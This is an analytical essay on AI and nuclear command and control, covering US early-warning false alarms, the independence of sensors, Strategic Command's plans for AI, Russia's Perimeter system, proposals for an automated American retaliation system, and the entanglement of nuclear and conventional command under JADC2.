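If these guesses are right, the president has about ten minutes to decide. If the missiles took only 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have almost no time unless some steps overlapped. But this deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. The United States could also respond after the first explosions, or wait until the attack was over and use whatever weapons had survived, especially those on submarines. The government is deliberately unclear about which it would do.

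Software handles much of the early part of this sequence, but people carry out nearly all of the final steps. The published accounts describe no program that runs the whole sequence from the sensors to the launch keys. Of the four degrees of unification, the system has clearly reached only the lowest, shared data. The president holds release authority, and an order passes through several people before a missile is launched. The two-person rule applies at every stage below the president, but not to the president's own decision.

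### Always and never

Officials call positive and negative control together the "always/never" rule. The weapons must always work on the president's order, even after an attack has destroyed headquarters and killed leaders, and must never go off through accident, error or disobedience.

Many measures that guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons also make a valid launch order less likely to be carried out, and vice versa. An extra lock or a second key, for example, reduces the risk of unauthorised use but is one more thing that could fail when a launch is ordered. Adding another way to send the order makes it more likely to arrive, but an intruder or a rogue officer could use it too.

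The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 moved Washington towards negative control. Hays writes that some of President Kennedy's advisers felt at times that they were losing control of the nuclear forces, and it emerged that Air Force leaders had ordered aggressive flights by nuclear-armed bombers without the president's explicit approval. The crisis helped speed the spread of permissive action links. Their designers meant them to slow things down and give people a last chance to intervene, but in a program built for speed, that delay would tend to count as a defect.

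Cortino and Murphy describe one unusual product of positive control, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, developed in 1961, in which a missile would carry a transmitter aloft and broadcast launch codes to the forces below. The E-6B aircraft has a similar purpose today. If an attack destroys the command posts on the ground, a senior officer on board can direct nuclear operations with a staff of about 20, under secret rules on who inherits command. The aircraft can also send launch commands directly to the land-based missiles, bypassing the underground crews. This is the closest the present system comes to remote execution by one station, and the military put people aboard to operate it.

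The demand for positive control counts against a single AI system, even though a machine would not hesitate or disobey. An enemy who could destroy or corrupt that system would disarm the whole country at once. Cold War planners built alternate headquarters, command aircraft and overlapping radio links so that no such target would exist. A unified system would therefore risk failing both demands unless its builders made many copies of it, and copies of the same software share the same faults.

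### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two false warnings nearly became the hardest tests of negative control. In the first, on 9 November 1979, a recorded attack scenario set off an alarm and air-defence aircraft took off. Officers held a threat assessment conference but did not escalate it to a missile attack conference, in which they would have discussed a response with the president. They checked with the satellite and radar operating sites and learned that the sensors had detected nothing.

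Hays writes that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both put the nuclear forces on higher alert, but in its diplomatic account the US denied that this happened in 1979.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines. The number of missiles kept changing without any pattern. Bomber crews started their engines while the duty staff telephoned NORAD. NORAD's sensors showed no launches, and the crews stood down. The false warning returned three days later. Engineers traced the false warnings to a failed computer chip in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other headquarters. The equipment routinely sent messages reporting zero missiles when there was no attack, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

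The separation of NORAD from Strategic Air Command helped during a false alarm in 1980. Strategic Air Command's officers saw an attack on their screens, but they had to telephone NORAD, which had its own view of the sensors, to ask whether it was real. An automatic link from the warning display to the bombers would have bypassed that check.

NORAD later set up a separate site for testing software, so engineers would no longer run test data on the live computers. The Pentagon also issued guidance that warnings should rest on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites. Analysts call this dual phenomenology, though Hays could not find the term in any unclassified government document.

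Two kinds of sensor are useful because different things cause false alarms in each. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud might look like a rocket flame to an infrared satellite, but it would not appear on radar. The rising moon might look like a group of missiles on radar, but it has no rocket plume for the satellite to detect. A false alarm on both at once should therefore be extremely rare.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computers that processed or forwarded warnings from all the sensors, not from errors by a satellite or radar. A second type of sensor would not have helped an officer who saw only the combined display. Both alarms ended because people could check the separate sources.

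Radar coverage is also uneven. Hays notes that the United States closed its southward-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, while China tested a weapon in 2021 that could approach from the south. In such an attack, the president might have to rely more on satellites, with less chance of confirmation by radar.

### Why independence matters

Two sensors can protect against false alarms much better than one, but they can easily lose that protection. Suppose, for illustration, that on a given night a satellite system and a radar network each have a 0.001 probability of reporting an attack that is not happening. If their errors are independent, the probability that both report a false attack that night is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

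Now suppose that some errors have a common cause, such as a faulty computer that handles both feeds. Call the share of such errors b, and let it be 0.05, or one in twenty. The common cause strikes both feeds at once with probability bp, which is 0.00005. The remaining errors are still independent, so they coincide with probability ((1 − b)p)², about 0.0000009. The total is

bp + ((1 − b)p)² ≈ 0.000051.

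A joint false alarm is now about fifty times more likely than before, though each sensor is just as reliable. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term, the common cause. Coincidence would contribute as much only if b fell to about 0.001, meaning that only one error in a thousand was shared.

If one AI system interpreted both the satellite and radar data, a false alarm from one would probably be more likely to be confirmed by the other. A system that had learned to mistake some unusual pattern for an attack might find that pattern in the satellite data and then read an ambiguous radar return as confirmation. An officer would see two sensors agree because the same program had misread both.

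AI could also make each sensor more accurate, which would lower p. The table compares the two effects. All the values are invented.

| Case | False alarms per sensor (p) | Share with a common cause (b) | Both wrong at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent sensors | 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| A few shared causes | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.000051 |
| One AI reads both feeds, no gain in accuracy | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
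| One AI reads both feeds and halves each sensor's errors | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the AI has halved each sensor's errors, but the chance of a joint false alarm is twice as high as in the second row because the share of errors common to both sensors is four times as large. A buyer who tested the feeds one at a time would see the drop in errors but not the higher chance of a joint false alarm.

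The model is crude. It leaves out the officers who judge the warning, and it leaves out missed attacks, which a program that combines both feeds might reduce. No outsider knows the real values of p and b. Still, the model suggests that each feed should have a separate program, built by different people from different data, and that officers should compare the results. Even then, the two programs would share some errors, because real missile attacks are so rare that both would probably learn from the same few test launches and simulations.

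The Pentagon is considering the combined approach. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has announced plans for software that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss, Agahi reports. Such a tool could be very useful for spotting threats early, but it should not also count as the second, independent source that confirms them. Shanahan has warned that using AI to merge different sources "may create false confidence" in what leaders see, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

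The United States already uses "classic" AI, meaning programs with fixed rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists held in February 2025. The participants considered this use low-stakes and were more worried about generative AI, which produces text and images. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but the 1980 failure occurred in far simpler equipment, so where a program sits in the chain may matter as much as its type.

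### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Saltini and colleagues note that Strategic Command's annual statement to Congress had a section on AI and nuclear command for the first time in 2025. Its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, wanted AI mainly to process data. Satellites and other sensors collect far more than analysts can read, and he complained of terabytes that would otherwise "hit the floor". He also hoped AI would help him share information faster with allies and keep track of the current state of his own forces.

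Cotton's second aim was decision support. In a 2024 talk reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he imagined a president asking him for a particular kind of strike. He might currently have to promise an answer in a couple of hours, but with AI he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes.

Other officers described more routine tasks for AI at a conference in 2025. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. He said signals might travel in a hundred directions, some compromised, and no human operator could tell which to trust. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment would need maintenance and to analyse cybersecurity trends.

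All of them excluded the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cotton said that AI must never make such decisions, and that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a war in *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, said that a human, the president, would always decide. Congress has taken a similar position.

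These promises cover the final decision but leave many of the steps before it unrestricted. A program that prepares options in two minutes would determine which choices the president sees, in what order and with what predicted results. If the same program also draws on conventional plans, this is advice, the second degree of unification. Hays thinks better-designed AI could make warnings clearer and so allow a longer conference with more people. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that fast analysis would instead encourage fast decisions. They also pointed out that leaders could gain time in other ways, and that nobody had compared AI with those alternatives. A firm policy of waiting out an attack, for instance, would give a president more time than any software could.

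A faulty message-routing program could delay or lose a genuine order, but it could not forge one as long as crews check each order against sealed codes. It would therefore threaten positive control more than negative control. Hays warns that a program that reroutes messages around damage might also cut out some of the people who are supposed to take part in a decision. He rates this a medium risk. He rates routine monitoring and maintenance as low risk, and puts uses such as automated threat assessment by models that nobody can inspect in the highest category.

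Neuman described a narrower human role than Gebara did. He said that people must stay in the loop to make sure the data are right, because an AI system is only as good as its data. He also said that if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to tell whether the output was sound. People could not check the data from the program's output alone, so they would need access to the original sources, as the officers had in 1979 and 1980.

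Cotton seemed aware of some of these problems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he called for research into cascading effects between AI models and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". The specialists who met four months later knew of no US guidance or measures for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command. Testing would be hard in any case. Shanahan argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis.

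Progress has been slower than the speeches might suggest. According to War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in a June 2026 interview that nuclear AI had become a lower priority at the Pentagon, though some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published the same month, gave a more alarming account, calling AI in the nuclear forces "a reality we're hurtling toward". Both can be right if Scharre and Depp are describing present priorities and The New Republic is describing where things are heading.

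The US seems to be moving towards greater use of AI. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising nuclear command and the nuclear forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Old equipment explains part of the delay in adopting AI. The workshop found that much of the US system was not modern enough to run AI in operations, but the modernisation programme will remove that obstacle. The participants saw a chance to decide where AI should be off limits before the new equipment arrives.

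### What secrecy hides

Outsiders know the general sequence from warning to launch because officials have described it for decades, but they know much less about how the machines are connected. The Pentagon classifies the rules for certifying nuclear command equipment. Certification is meant to establish that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, but newer satellites, some of them commercial, may soon contribute warning data without being certified. Hays asks how much weight officers should give such data, and the public cannot find out what they will decide.

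Secrecy also covers the modern coded locks, the official details of the alert scale and the procedure for passing command to an officer in an aircraft. Little is public about mobile command posts on the ground. Hays found no public evidence that American submarine captains carry sealed instructions for use if all communications fail, as British captains do, but this is weak evidence that they don't, because such instructions could be secret. The current edition of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook gives less detail than earlier editions on how launch messages travel.

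The most important unpublished fact about AI in the command system is what each program can connect to. An official can truthfully promise that a person will make the decision without saying whether one program now interprets both the satellite and radar feeds. Strategic Command could publish whether it does without revealing codes or war plans.

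## Russia's Perimeter and the proposal for an American version

Soviet leaders shared Eisenhower's fear that an attack might leave nobody able to order retaliation. Their command system concentrated decisions in so few hands that losing the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Pavel Podvig edited.

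Perimeter is a Soviet-built system whose rockets carry radio transmitters, which can pass a launch order to the nuclear forces after an attack has destroyed the usual links. The Soviet government ordered its development in August 1974, according to the missile-history website missilery.info. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which draws on a *Wired* interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Western writers usually call the system the Dead Hand, a name that suggests more automation than most of the evidence supports.

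### How an order would reach the missiles

After a warning of attack, the country's leader can issue a "preliminary command", which connects the links of the command system so that a launch order could pass through them later. The preliminary command does not itself launch anything. The leader would probably decide at the same time whether to permit retaliation without a further order.

In Russia's Perimeter system, a command centre can order a strike with its own codes if the leader has given permission in advance, sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and the equipment confirms that contact with the leader has failed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a network that measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.

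Each condition guards against a different mistake. An earthquake might resemble an explosion, and a severed cable might look like the death of the leadership, but neither could set off a strike without the leader's permission. Once the leader had given permission during a crisis, only the sensors and the crew could prevent a mistaken strike.

The historian David Hoffman places that crew in hardened concrete globes deep underground. In a passage from his book *The Dead Hand*, quoted by Warrior Maven, he writes that the duty officers could launch the command rockets if all three conditions held. The rockets would then fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could fire without their own crews doing anything. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

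The Soviet military tested Perimeter's whole launch chain on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with people who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, giving the station part of the unlocking code and allowing it to act alone. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

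The wider Soviet command system also used equipment to restrain the leader. It would not transmit a launch order unless the early-warning system had first sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would both have had to order officers to create that signal by hand, whereas an American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

### The dispute over the crew

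The published accounts agree that a person has to switch Perimeter on and that the missiles can fire without their local crews. They disagree about what happens in the bunker between those two steps.

Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. In his account, the system detected the explosions and the loss of contact, composed the launch order and sent it to the command rockets, which launched automatically. Hoffman and Yarynich, by contrast, describe officers who received the authority to launch and could use it.

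The chapter in Podvig's book may reconcile the conflicting accounts. The designers first planned an automatic mode. A leader who saw early signs of an attack would start a timer, and the command rockets would launch when it ran out unless somebody sent an order to stop. People would have been on the loop, able only to cancel the launch. According to the chapter, the planners rejected this mode because the order to stop might not get through, and "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed it. In the version that entered service, a person at a command centre had to order the launch.

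The limited evidence favours the view that the crew would have had a real decision to make. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no public information about Russian nuclear command, and the notes rely mostly on Blair's later work and on Yarynich. *Wired* also relied on Yarynich, so several accounts that seem to confirm one another come from the same few people. It is also unclear how freely the officers could have chosen. They would have been in a sealed bunker, with permission already given and their country under nuclear attack, and might have acted exactly as a machine would.

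Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was built to restrain Soviet leaders, according to the *Wired* passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. Without it, he might have felt that he had to launch at once. The explanation is plausible, though it comes from men who had worked for the system they were defending.

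### What Russia has now

Russia still has Perimeter. General Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in the missile forces, told a Russian weekly that the system worked and had even improved, according to Russian Defense Policy. He added that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig's website, reported an apparent test of Sirena-M, a new command missile for Perimeter, in June 2022. A later post found signs in August satellite images that it was replacing an older type at Yur'ya.

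In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, the *Sunday Times* and the Russian investigative group Dossier Center described large building works at Object 1335, a command bunker inside a Urals mountain. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian summary, reports that Danwatch examined more than two million procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the army bought over 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. According to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis saw the work as a large modernisation of the Dead Hand and attributed it to Russian concern about growing US capabilities. Tom Røseth of Norway's military academy linked the work to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

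Many news reports called this the return of the Dead Hand. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replied that Russia had never switched the system off, so it could not have reactivated it. He accepts that Russia has significantly upgraded the bunker but sees no sign that the principles of Russian command have changed. The steel and cable orders are some evidence for his view, since an army would buy both to make a bunker harder to destroy. But it is impossible to tell from them whether new software inside the bunker has taken over any of the crew's work.

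### What Petrov added

Stanislav Petrov's false alarm came before Perimeter entered service. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for the Oko early-warning satellites. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. The computer showed a handful of American missile launches. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed the launches.

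According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the computer automatically sent alarms like the one Petrov received up the chain of command, and Petrov contributed his judgment that this one was wrong. In the popular version, he prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning to himself. Schwartz and Horowitz repeat part of that version when they write that he decided not to report the warning. At least three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, would have assessed the alarm. Podvig argues that if all of them had been fooled, the most drastic result would have been a preliminary command. The Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory.

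Podvig's edited book is hard to reconcile with this, because it describes launching on warning as a main option in Soviet doctrine. But it also says that the "missile attack" signal normally required radar to confirm what the satellites had detected. On either account, a satellite alarm alone should not have led to a launch. Bruce Blair was less confident, and thought that leaders who had been told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to respond would have decided to retaliate.

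Petrov's contribution was therefore smaller than in the legend, but still important. The satellites' designers were especially proud that computers did the assessment instead of people, and the computer was wrong. Petrov used two facts that the computer's assessment left out, the odd size of the attack and the silence of the radars. Programmers could have written both into a rule, but only if they had thought of them beforehand. Such a rule could also have dismissed a real attack, because an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

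Human judgment did not always correct Soviet computers the way Petrov's did when he doubted an alarm. In the same period, Moscow used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggression, so its forecast agreed with them. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a US government review that found this bias contributed to the war scare of November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

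### Retaliation without air defence

Soviet air defence and nuclear command shared data, which is the lowest degree of unification. Missile warnings such as Petrov's alarm went to both the central command post of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Published descriptions of Perimeter show no closer link. It does not track aircraft or direct fighters, and it has no role in firing the nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow.

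A single Perimeter signal could reach land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. With a crew in the bunker, this is shared execution, and the rejected timer would have raised it to shared release authority. In both cases, the sharing is limited to the nuclear forces. Perimeter could remain simple because it only had to establish that an attack had happened and that nobody was answering, and then repeat an order prepared in advance. Air defence requires a fresh judgment about every track, so a program built for Perimeter's task would be of almost no use for it. Connecting the two would also add ways for Perimeter to fail.

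Perimeter is mixed evidence for Peter Singer's argument that leaders do not give up control over nuclear war. Soviet leaders arranged for others to launch after their deaths, but they kept the power to switch the system on and rejected the version that could have acted without a person. Blair pointed out that the United States had handled the same problem with "less technical gadgetry" and more delegation, in arrangements like Eisenhower's that lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

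### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving a president less time to respond. A surprise attack might destroy the leadership or its communication links before anyone could give an order. If a machine guaranteed the response, an enemy would gain nothing by attacking the leadership first. In a second article, they argued that the need had grown.

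*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply in the same publication, argued that the new Russian weapons had changed little. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long flight, so leaders would have more time to move or respond. The Poseidon torpedo can attack ports and coastal cities, but it cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien thought Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had openly explained.

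Singer's estimate that hypersonic weapons could cut decision time to under ten minutes seems to contradict O'Brien on Avangard, but the two may be measuring different things. A glide vehicle can take longer to arrive than a ballistic missile and still leave less time after radar confirmation, because it flies lower and ground radars detect it later. Infrared satellites would detect the launch of either weapon.

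O'Brien's other main objection was that an AI would have unreliable information in a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to a computer's mastery of the board game Go, but both players in Go can see every piece. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then start to destroy them. O'Brien doubted that automated systems could cope with this, since they often struggled even with clear data. That doubt is much weaker now because AI has improved so much since 2019. Deception is still a problem because even a more capable program depends on the data from its sensors.

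O'Brien did want AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 American aircraft and satellites photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading near a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but CIA analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that made the connection in time could have warned President Kennedy's advisers, who were considering an invasion, that nuclear warheads might already be on the island. He preferred cheaper and more familiar ways to ensure retaliation, such as mobile command posts, sealed letters for submarine captains, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air.

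Lowther and McGiffin's two reasons require different machines. A machine meant to guarantee retaliation can wait, as Perimeter does, until bombs have exploded and contact with the leadership has been lost. It needs no special speed or intelligence, and missile submarines already provide much of the same assurance. To make up for a shrinking decision time, a machine would have to act on a warning before anything had exploded. That would repeat the situation of September 1983 without Petrov or the command centres above him. AI would be most useful in the second machine, which is also much more dangerous than the first.

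Neither Perimeter nor the proposed American system would give one machine control of both nuclear launch and air defence. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to automate nuclear retaliation, but they did not propose putting the same system in charge of air defence or conventional aircraft. Their article does show that serious people can want a machine to have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The US government has not adopted the idea.

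### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to deter a nuclear attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a more aggressive use, in which a state seizes territory and announces that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone interferes.

Their reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer takes that into account only if someone has programmed it to. A leader might therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer.

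Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain and registered their hypotheses beforehand. All three used the same story, set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. Participants first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In this version, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

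The first experiment, in September 2023, included 800 members of the public, with about 400 reading each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, included about 1,060. Its wording was milder because it left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order.

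In the first experiment, making the threat explicit raised the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, from 35% to 56%. Support for defying the warning fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
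| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Higher, not significant | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The MPs are the most relevant group, and their answers are the hardest to interpret. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in control. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The experiment did not test either explanation. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible, which was true of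 the public but not of the MPs.

The experiments randomized which version people read, or which they read first, so they are good evidence that the idea of automation can itself change people's answers. They are much weaker evidence about a real crisis, in which ministers would consult allies and argue over intelligence for days. Everyone also read in the story that the machine was on, which settled the hardest question for them. A real government would struggle to verify this, and a leader who claimed to have given up control could keep a hidden off switch.

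The surveys also covered only the targets of a threat. They suggest what a leader might gain by automating a launch, but not whether any leader would risk an accident to get it. In the one real case, the wish to frighten an enemy seems to have been a weak motive, because a machine can frighten only an enemy who knows about it, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret. Blair described the system to the American public in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

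An automated threat of this kind would bring nuclear launch closer to air defence than Perimeter does. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The machine in the survey would fire when it detected conventional missiles or strike aircraft, which air-defence crews look for every day and sometimes misidentify. To make such a threat, a state would have to connect its air-surveillance data to its nuclear weapons.

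## Joining nuclear and conventional command in the United States and China

No state has publicly made an automated nuclear threat of this kind. But the United States and China each use some of their satellites, communication links and weapons for both nuclear and conventional war, which analysts call entanglement. This happened without AI, because separate equipment is expensive and because a radar cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. The important question for unified control is whether nuclear and conventional forces share only data, or also a system that can send orders to both.

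### Equipment with two jobs

The infrared satellites that would give the first warning of a nuclear attack also detect the heat of other large rockets. In a regional war, they could help missile-defence crews find conventional missiles aimed at a US base. Some of the large warning radars are also used for missile defence, according to a January 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service.

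The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. The Pentagon hardened them to keep working in a nuclear war. Gebara (2026) told Congress in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that they replaced their 1980s predecessors in 2025. The satellites relay orders but play no part in choosing them, so the two kinds of force share only a communications channel here.

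The B-52 bomber can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and so can the F-35A fighters that the US Air Force has certified for nuclear bombs. An enemy who sees a B-52 take off cannot tell which kind it is carrying. The crew knows, but still needs a presidential order before using a nuclear weapon.

The nuclear policy scholar James Acton argued in 2018 that equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. In a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, for example, China might jam a communications satellite to stop American ships from coordinating. If the satellite also carried nuclear orders, officers at Strategic Command would lose one of their links to the bombers and have to judge whether China was trying to win a naval battle or preparing a nuclear strike. An American attack on Chinese radars could leave officers in Beijing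 with the same problem.

### RAND's answer

In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Snyder and Blanc replied that such fears are overstated and the risks manageable. They argue that the United States never kept nuclear and conventional command apart. During the Cold War it had a few purely nuclear systems, such as the rockets that would have broadcast launch codes, but tactical nuclear weapons were so common that ordinary military communications had to serve them too. They found no evidence that anyone had designed separate systems to prevent accidental escalation. Planners mainly wanted command systems that would survive long enough to control a limited nuclear war.

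Senior officers give different accounts of whether nuclear and conventional command were ever separate. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that the military had never achieved this separation and never would, according to C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). Lieutenant General Gebara, one of the two generals who sponsored the RAND research, told an interviewer that nuclear command was "completely separate" when he was a lieutenant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He may have been describing the equipment he saw as a junior officer, while Snyder and Blanc were studying documents about the whole system.

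Separation would also be hard to prove. An adversary would need constant, intrusive inspections to confirm that a satellite served only nuclear forces. Even then, the United States could start using it for conventional orders once a war began.

Snyder and Blanc accept that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces creates some risks. If many systems can carry a nuclear order, losing any one of them matters less. This makes command more robust, but it also gives an enemy less reason to spare each system. If those systems have no protection against nuclear effects, an enemy might use a few nuclear weapons to cripple US conventional forces. A president who lost links faster than expected might escalate early, for fear of losing more. Governments would also find it harder to signal restraint, because an enemy might notice that dedicated nuclear links had stayed quiet but could learn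 much less from watching a shared network.

Snyder and Blanc mostly recommend preparation. They say the military should work out how its command systems would degrade under attack, tell leaders in advance what to expect, and decide how many dedicated systems to keep for signalling. This could steady an American president, but it would do much less to prevent a misreading in Beijing. Snyder and Blanc concede that managing escalation takes restraint on both sides.

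The report's historical evidence shows that nuclear and conventional forces have long shared command systems, but not that sharing is safe. The report acknowledges that conventional and cyber weapons can now threaten nuclear command systems in ways they could not during the Cold War. The longer study behind it is not public, so outsiders cannot check much of the historical evidence. The report also focuses on attacks on shared systems rather than faults inside them, such as the stray exercise data of 1979 and the failed chip of 1980.

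### What JADC2 would join

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 and renamed it Combined JADC2 in 2023 to reflect the importance of sharing data with allies. It is a concept meant to guide many programmes rather than a single machine. Hoehn (2022) told Congress in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* that the Pentagon compares it to the ride-hailing company Uber. Just as Uber's software matches a passenger with a nearby driver, JADC2 would match a target with a suitable weapon, even if one service had found the target and another owned the weapon.

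Much of this work is currently done by hand. In what the military calls "swivel chair" analysis, analysts in an operations centre read data from several screens and type it into another system, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions: "sense", "make sense" and "act". Sensing means collecting and combining data from all the services. Making sense means analysing the data and predicting what an enemy will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to making sense. Acting means making a decision and sending it out, which the strategy treats as human judgment with technical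 support.

The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command. The public summary has one sentence on it: "Where appropriate, the JADC2 approach will collaborate and integrate with Nuclear C2 and Communications." The line of effort on data, by comparison, has six specific objectives.

That sentence does not define "integrate". The rest of the summary covers data standards, networks, training and security, and contains no plan for a common system that could order a nuclear launch, so the word most naturally means shared data and links, without control of nuclear weapons.

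Officials' remarks fit this reading. Richard told the senators that JADC2 and nuclear command had to overlap to a "great extent". General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had called the two "intertwined" in 2020, as Klare reports, but added that some nuclear elements would have to stay separate. Neither man said publicly where the boundary would be. The detailed implementation plan, which contains classified material, may define it more exactly.

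Elsewhere in the strategy, the Pentagon expected AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" at every level of command. Commanders would approve a package of actions in advance, and the approval would take effect when a specified event occurred. Eisenhower gave similar advance approval for nuclear air-defence weapons in 1956. The Pentagon's passage does not mention nuclear weapons or propose giving these authorities to software, but a program could easily apply a rule triggered by a defined event. These authorities are the part of JADC2 most likely to lead to shared release authority for conventional weapons.

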